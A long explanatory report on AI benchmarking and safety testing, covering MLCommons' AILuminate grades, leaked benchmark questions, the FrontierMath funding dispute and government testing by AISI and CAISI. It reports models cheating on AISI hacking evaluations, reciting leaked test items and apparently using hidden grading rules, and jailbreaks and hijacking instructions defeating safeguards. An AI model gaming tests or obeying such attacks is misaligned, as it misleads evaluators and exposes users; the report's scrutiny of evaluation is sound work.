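Below them, MLCommons lists three systems that qualified for the ranking but have no published grade: Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results, and MLCommons doesn't specify which. NVIDIA's case is awkward because the company belongs to the working group that develops AILuminate and employs Ghosh, the paper's first author. A company can therefore help write the test and keep its own model out of the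 published results, though the missing grade doesn't show that the Nemotron model did badly.

For Chinese, MLCommons has published only a trial with 15 anonymous systems, 13 of which got Good or Very Good. These grades are not equivalent to the English ones. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a report on one of the systems, imply a reference rate of about 60% for weapons, against 24% in English. A chatbot with violations in a quarter of its responses about weapons would get Very Good in Chinese and Good in English. In nine of the 12 categories, three times the reference rate is more than 100%, so no system can be graded Poor. The reference rates may be higher in Chinese because the small models are less safe in that language or because the judges raise more false alarms.

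In June 2026 MLCommons still described its Chinese and Hindi tests as in development. All the systems it has graded by name date from 2024. Their developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Ai2, have since released newer models, so the grades are of little use to anyone choosing a chatbot in late 2026.

### Jailbreaks and agents

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark tests harmful requests with and without jailbreaks and compares the results. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap".

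According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, and none got better than Good. Five fell from Good to Poor. Given the grade cut-offs, their violations must have at least doubled, from no more than 23.1% of responses to at least 46.3%. MLCommons reports that every system did worse under attack, but the other four systems' scores did not fall far enough to change their grades.

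Even these results may make the systems look safer than they are. In a small study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to each model and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The jailbreak benchmark was still a draft in June 2026, and MLCommons does not name systems in drafts. This protects companies from the errors of an unfinished test, but it also means buyers can't use the results.

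MLCommons has made more progress on testing agents' speed than their safety, and its speed tests don't show buyers whether an agent can be trusted. In July 2026 it added a test of how efficiently hardware runs agents on business tasks. Workato, Xu's company, wrote the tasks with AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and MLCommons, according to *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026). MLPerf Inference v6.1 also has tests for agents on local devices and for systems that look up documents before they answer, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Digital Matters, 2026).

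Work on that question began at a 2025 meeting of 34 organizations. MLCommons (2025) asked them which evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. MLCommons argues that research benchmarks can show that an agent can do a task but are too unreliable for deciding whether to launch it. In May 2026 its agent group was still developing a standard and had no public grades for named agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

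### Who writes the rules, and who may publish

A consortium can bring together expertise that no university group has, and it could pay for tens of thousands of new prompts, while most leaderboards reuse old benchmarks. Companies are also more likely to use a test they helped design. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the contributors, along with universities and nonprofits.

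The usual objection is that these companies write the tests for their own products. This applies to MLPerf as well, but there the companies' interests conflict, because AMD loses sales if NVIDIA bends a rule. In safety testing, by contrast, every developer benefits from a lenient standard. AILuminate also lacks an equivalent of MLPerf's peer review, since MLCommons runs the official test itself and even the tested developer can't see which responses failed. The first grades don't suggest favoritism, as the large models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all got only Good. The more plausible danger is that the scale makes most products look acceptable, and 12 of the first 15 systems got Good or better.

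The written safeguards against conflicts of interest are thin. The working group makes design decisions by consensus, and the board is supposed to balance large companies, small companies and academia. MLCommons addresses the problem by citing its directors' legal duties to the organization, the open process and the outside prompt suppliers, but it mentions no rule requiring people to step aside from decisions that affect their employer. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'", even though its own rules allow a permanent ban for cheating. That claim is hard to believe given what happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results, but paying did not affect their grades.

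Some of MLCommons' rules are better than those of other leaderboards. A company that advertises a grade must sell the system with the same weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested. This rule would have prevented the Llama 4 Maverick episode on Chatbot Arena if someone had checked compliance, but MLCommons relies partly on developers' declarations.

The rules on publication are much harder to defend. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* "strictly prohibit" anyone from publishing unofficial results, including results from the 1,200 open prompts. MLCommons has good reason to stop companies from advertising practice scores as official grades, but requiring a clear label would do that. As written, the ban also covers a researcher who finds that a chatbot graded "Very Good" does badly on the open prompts. The prompts' license lets anyone reuse them, so the researcher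 could perhaps publish without using the AILuminate name, but few would want to risk a dispute with the trademark owner. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks, even though Hugging Face found out why its MMLU scores were wrong by making that kind of comparison.

Developers can practice in private with the official judges, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict limit on the number of evaluations among the safeguards that MLCommons had not adopted. MLCommons (2026) announced in February that it would offer practice and official tests as a service, partly to help companies show that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The companies it grades would then be its customers as well as its members. MLCommons could publish the judges' error rates and each system's exact rate of violations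 without revealing any hidden prompts, and it could stop members from withholding their results.

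## 2024 to 2026: Secret test questions and the FrontierMath dispute

MLCommons hides half of AILuminate's prompts so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Every evaluator faces this tradeoff. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how badly secrecy can go wrong. At its release in November 2024, few people knew that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the answers. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems.

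### What happens to published questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains unusually direct evidence of leaks. The researchers tested four *base models*, which have had only general training and continue whatever text they are given. They gave each model some solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. In one HumanEval problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble". None of this text was in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training.

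The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the official answer all matched, ignoring capitals and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
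| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the new average penalizes recitation and does not estimate ability. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. It had therefore answered about 92% of the recited questions correctly and about 86% of the others. If it had never seen the others, the leak raised its original score by only about 5 points, not 74. However, it may have seen them too, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

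Testing models on fresh questions is a better way to find out how much a leak helped. The same researchers ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

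Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to draw on grading rules that it had never been given. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading program. Its predecessor did so on one task. In a separate trial, the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. It listed the four vocal ranges that the grading program checks, which the task doesn't mention. That example is weak evidence on its own, because choral music textbooks give typical ranges, but the rise from one task to nine is harder to explain as guesswork.

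Publishing questions at least lets people find faults in them. WorkBench, a 2024 test of office tasks, received a corrected version in 2026. The same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected version, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026). The corrections changed the answer or wording of 56 tasks (8% of the total), and repairs to the grading brought the share of affected tasks to about 14%. The corrected version took two years to appear, so publishing questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for errors.

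### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write original problems with answers that a program can check. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions, so guessing almost never works. Most problems take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and can see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results. However, it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, so OpenAI can prevent an outside audit of a test used to rank its own models.

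The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or store them in common online tools. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that most of the mathematicians expected the questions to stay fully private and only Epoch AI to run the test. Epoch AI had told only some of them that an AI company was funding the benchmark.

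Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the funding before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024. It received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved about 2%. That day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

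The LessWrong post made this public in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that it had been a mistake not to be more open and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

It is still unclear what the contract barred Epoch AI from telling contributors. Besiroglu said that it barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access. In its clarification, Epoch AI said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts could be true if only OpenAI's name was secret. But Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that contributors who explicitly asked had learned about OpenAI's funding, whereas Besiroglu had said that Epoch AI did not name the company.

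The first descriptions of the holdout set were also misleading. Besiroglu called it "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch AI was still developing it, and according to the clarification, OpenAI would receive its 50 questions without the solutions. Nobody had yet checked the o3 score independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed the score but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

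### Whether the access helped OpenAI

Several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company with the answers can gain an advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on the problems. It can test every experimental model and keep whichever training methods raise the score, which tunes its model to the test. A rival without the answers gets only the scores that Epoch AI publishes for its finished models.

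Besiroglu's defence was that AI companies themselves benefit from a test their models have not seen. This is a good argument about internal research, where a company that fools itself wastes money. It is weaker for a product launch, where a misleadingly high score can still attract customers and investors.

Epoch AI's tests gave much lower scores than OpenAI's. For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI published its o3 results on 18 April 2025. The public version of o3 scored about 10%.

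These gaps are not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, since that would have raised the scores in both companies' tests. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a better agent scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI also released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in December. Such large gaps seem unusual. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own for models from 2023 to 2025, most agreed closely.

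A better check is to compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI can see with its scores on problems it can't. Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI commissioned later, allows this comparison. Two of the problems are public, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 it couldn't (50%). An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld 20 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

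Epoch AI reasonably concluded that there was no sign of overfitting. But GPT-5.2 Pro's 32-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so the hidden problems may well be easier, which could mask a modest advantage on the other 28. Epoch AI could check this by publishing how Google's and Anthropic's models score on the same two groups.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2%. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the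 original 350.

Model rankings stayed similar, but every model's score rose, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The errors had probably distorted Epoch AI's research as well. In October 2025 it pooled all its model runs on Tiers 1 to 3 and found that 165 of 290 problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that more runs would not raise the share solved above 70%. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. The true share of faulty problems was about four times that allowance, so many of the 125 unsolved problems may have been faulty rather than hard. Readers could not have noticed this because they couldn't see the problems.

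The faulty answers could help settle the argument about training. A model that had memorized the answer key would have repeated the key's errors and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them, so the general rise in scores is mild evidence against memorization. Epoch AI could publish how often each model gave one of the wrong official answers, without revealing any problems.

### Epoch AI's new terms

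In June 2025 Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI promised to own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders when it released a benchmark. Tier 4 was already under way, and OpenAI got exclusive access to part of it.

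The terms for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate set of unsolved problems, are much better. The foundation Schmidt Sciences paid for the work, and anyone can read the problems. Companies can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI commits to offering this access uniformly, with no exclusive deals. Epoch AI's results page for the original FrontierMath now discloses OpenAI's funding and access. Its *Our Funding* page gives the amounts of large donations, but it lists OpenAI as a partner without giving the amount OpenAI paid.

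### Evaluators with customers to please

Epoch AI sold a test to a company that it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) warned about a related conflict, in which an evaluator also sells training data to the companies it ranks and could favor these customers by choosing questions that suit their models. Its main case is Scale AI, which ran a leaderboard called SEAL with secret prompts and expert graders, and listed OpenAI and Cohere among its customers. Meta, another developer, bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025. Maini also had a commercial interest in the field, having worked for DatologyAI, which prepares training data.

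Bansal and Maini argue that bias can arise even if everyone is honest. If the same experts write a customer's training examples and later grade the test, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Bansal and Maini's other example is Chatbot Arena, where the voters are anonymous and developers can train on released prompts.

To measure the effect of shared graders, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the experts of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both "companies" then compared the two trained models on about 800 new prompts:

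| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

GPT-4o's judgments put its own student model 7 Elo points ahead, while Claude's put its student model 81 points ahead. Such a difference would matter a great deal on a leaderboard.

The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters, but not which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude and suggest that the two judges may work differently. But both figures come from the same shift of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The model trained on Claude's answers might be better, in which case GPT-4o was the biased judge. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped identify the biased one. A company's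 pool of human experts is likely to have more varied tastes than a single AI model, and Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings.

Those who run hidden tests reply that secrecy is the best protection against training on the questions, and that paid experts write better prompts than those available online. Bansal and Maini accept these advantages, but they want evaluators to disclose their financial interests and to keep the people who produce training data separate from those who run tests. Both demands are reasonable, and neither requires an evaluator to reveal any questions. Before accepting a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence (Epoch AI's *Support Us*). That protects what Epoch AI publishes, but it doesn't help if the partner already has the answers.

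### How testing a closed model reveals the questions

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send each question there. Encryption protects the question in transit, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. The developer can then store the question and use it later. The developer doesn't receive the official answer, but it can pay experts to work one out.

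More companies have therefore received FrontierMath questions than the contract with OpenAI suggests. To test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems on Google's and xAI's websites. For its October 2025 study, it used credits from OpenAI to run GPT-5 on the private Tier 1 to Tier 3 problems 32 times.

Some companies offer business customers a service that stores no prompts. This lowers the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's claim. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought OpenAI was unlikely to collect test questions from its records, partly because employees might expose the practice. This is plausible, but it relies on the company's behavior rather than a technical safeguard. Evaluators can avoid the problem with open-weight models by running them on their own computers.

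### Ways around the dilemma

The simplest compromise is to publish a small sample. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Readers can learn a lot from a random sample. With errors in 42% of problems, 12 chosen at random would include about five faulty ones. But an evaluator that publishes its most carefully checked problems will make the whole set look better than it is.

LiveBench relies on new questions rather than secret ones. It adds problems every month from recent programming contests, mathematics and reasoning challenges, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). A model can't have trained on a problem written after its training ended. But scores from different months come from different questions. If one model scores 70% in May and another scores 66% in June, the June questions may have been harder. The organizers have to retest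 the older model on the June questions to find out, and its developer may have withdrawn it. Monthly deadlines also leave less time to check the answers.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on visual puzzles, divides its secret questions by how likely they are to leak. It uses a "semi-private" set for commercial models, whose developers could record the puzzles, and a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access. This protects the private set well, but the best-known closed models can't be tested on it, and results from the two sets are comparable only if the puzzles are equally hard.

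An independent evaluator can also run a developer's system on sealed questions. In a test described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into a new mathematics system, and its developers did not look at the questions or the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. This is much better than letting developers test themselves, but outsiders have to trust both Epoch AI and the developers. The system also had no limit on computing, unlike the models in Epoch AI's usual tests. Sealing the questions did not fix the errors in them, which affected 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems.

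Another approach is to publish questions that nobody can answer yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A separate program checks that the model proved the exact statement without adding assumptions or changing definitions. There is no answer key to leak or get wrong, and outsiders can check every accepted proof.

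With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%) and the other four models solved none, so the test so far barely distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. A model can also score too low if it finds a correct argument but can't express it in Lean. Once a solution is published, the problem is no longer a good test of later models, because they may have learned the solution from the web.

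First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, avoids Lean by using problems that its contributors have already solved but not published. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and seven of the problems had at least one solution that passed. Thirty expert referees had to read the 39 submissions, and referees would have to read the submissions from every new system too.

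## 2023 to 2026: Governments as testers

Government institutes can often test a model before customers get it, and developers sometimes switch off its safeguards for them. Epoch AI, by contrast, had to enter some of its secret questions on websites that any customer could use. Britain's AISI has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

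Early testing gives a developer time to fix what the institute finds. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Switching off a model's safeguards lets testers see the most it can do. If a model with its usual filters refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill. They need to know because someone may later get around the filters or steal the model.

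Governments also have classified knowledge that can't go into a public benchmark. For example, officials with security clearance can write a test on biological weapons and judge which answers would help an attacker. In the US, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Senator Budd's office (2026) notes that an executive order of 2 June 2026 gave classified testing of hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

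### Voluntary agreements and one binding law

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no legal power to demand a model. It depends on agreements with companies, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to act on its findings. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

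In August the White House finalized a separate set of voluntary hacking tests. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The government could publish the testing rules without releasing the test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI and Anthropic face the same test.

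The American government can still stop a model by other means. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the evaluation had little influence on the decision. Political officials and business leaders fought over the outcome instead.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that, since 2 August 2026, has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is following the rules, or to investigate a Union-wide risk. It can demand access to a model through its interface and, if necessary, to its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3% of its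 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law's weakness is that most of its duties apply to models already on the European market, while AISI's voluntary access starts earlier. However, a company can end its cooperation with AISI but can't lawfully refuse a valid request from the Commission.

### AISI's findings and budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first overview in December 2025, after two years of testing. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Its experts took longer to find them in some newer models, so those models' safeguards had improved.

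AISI's estimates of AI progress in hacking have changed quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At the earlier rate, task length would nearly triple in a year, compared with almost sixfold growth at the later one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend, and it describes its set of tasks as narrow.

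In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A success rate can therefore overstate a model's skill unless someone checks the transcripts for cheating.

AISI has much more money than CAISI. DSIT plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, though inflation will reduce what the flat £60 million buys. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. Its figure for CAISI is higher because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

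### CAISI's grades for Chinese models

CAISI's best-known reports grade models from China, the main rival of the United States in AI. These reports are a good test of whether a government can evaluate models neutrally, because CAISI's instructions are openly partisan. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it is supposed to evaluate leading Chinese models. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, according to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name CAISI took in 2026.

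There was also a practical reason for the work. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, so many developers were building on software whose security no public body had assessed.

#### DeepSeek in 2025

The first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. These were the main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

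- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
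- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The second finding is the most useful to a buyer, because an outsider who hijacks an agent can steal an honest user's passwords. The jailbreak figures matter less for downloadable models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, because anyone who runs one can remove its refusals by training it further.

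Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared "American AI dominates" when he announced the results, and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified open-weight models, called the report a political attack and objected that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors. He was right to separate those accusations from what CAISI had measured. A model that is easy to hijack is a security risk whatever its maker intended, but that weakness does not mean the maker planted anything.

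The test of political narratives is one-sided because it measures agreement with one government's claims but not with the U.S. government's. A company that wants to know how a chatbot will discuss Taiwan can use the result, but a lower score doesn't show that an American model is politically neutral.

#### Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

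Anyone who read only the summary would have underrated Kimi, but CAISI also published the full table of scores. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, but Kimi led by 50.5% to 36.7% on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. Its 93.1% on SMT 2025, a mathematics contest, was the highest of the seven models in the comparison, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Kimi also beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

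In CAISI's test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points when users wrote in Chinese and 7% when they wrote in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, is the most careful of these reports. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

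| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
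| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined rating | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the combined rating with the Rasch model, the formula that Stanford uses for adaptive testing. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

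The dispute between two months and eight depends on the first three rows. On those benchmarks, DeepSeek averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. On the other six, they average 87.8% and 87.2%. CAISI gives each subject equal weight and divides that weight among the subject's benchmarks. With the nine benchmarks here, the first three would get half the total weight, because hacking and abstract puzzles have only one benchmark each.

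There is a good case for relying on the three decisive benchmarks, because the mathematics tests are close to saturation, with all three models above 90%, and DeepSeek may have trained on public questions. But CAISI developed two of the three, PortBench is private, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the best evidence that CAISI's own test designs didn't create the gap.

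To guard against bias, CAISI chose all the benchmarks before seeing the results and used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI would have had little reason to publish that comparison if it simply wanted to make Chinese models look bad.

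One remaining difference could favor the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek on rented computers it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the private questions. The developers of closed American models normally do receive them, so CAISI should state what it did to keep the questions out of later training.

#### Which reports the public sees

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Yet the news list of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, includes later reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

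This is stronger evidence of bias than anything in the scores. CAISI has kept testing American models, but the public now sees their results mainly as a comparison for Chinese ones. A buyer can read about a Chinese model's weak safeguards but can't find an equivalent report on an American one. Publishing only the results that suit the government misleads people even if the test itself is fair.

### When several institutes test the same model

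The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* was published on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before the expected publication of its weights. It reports two hacking tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

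The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as one against six about 6% of the time by chance, so the average number of steps is better evidence. The network had no defenders, which made the attack easier than it would be against a real company.

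The institutes switched off the safeguards of the closed American models for these tests. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore measure the models' maximum skill. With their safeguards on, the American models would give a member of the public less help.

When the two institutes tested models separately, their estimates differed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of eight months covered five subjects, so the two don't contradict each other. But the shorter British estimate is surprising, because hacking was one of the subjects in which CAISI found DeepSeek weakest.

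The international network of institutes has run joint exercises to find out where such differences come from. In the first exercise, held in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. A later exercise covered ten languages and found that safeguards held up better in some than in others. How closely the AI judges agreed with human graders also varied by language, so a difference between languages could come from either the model or the judge. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, and focused on testing methods rather than ranking the models.

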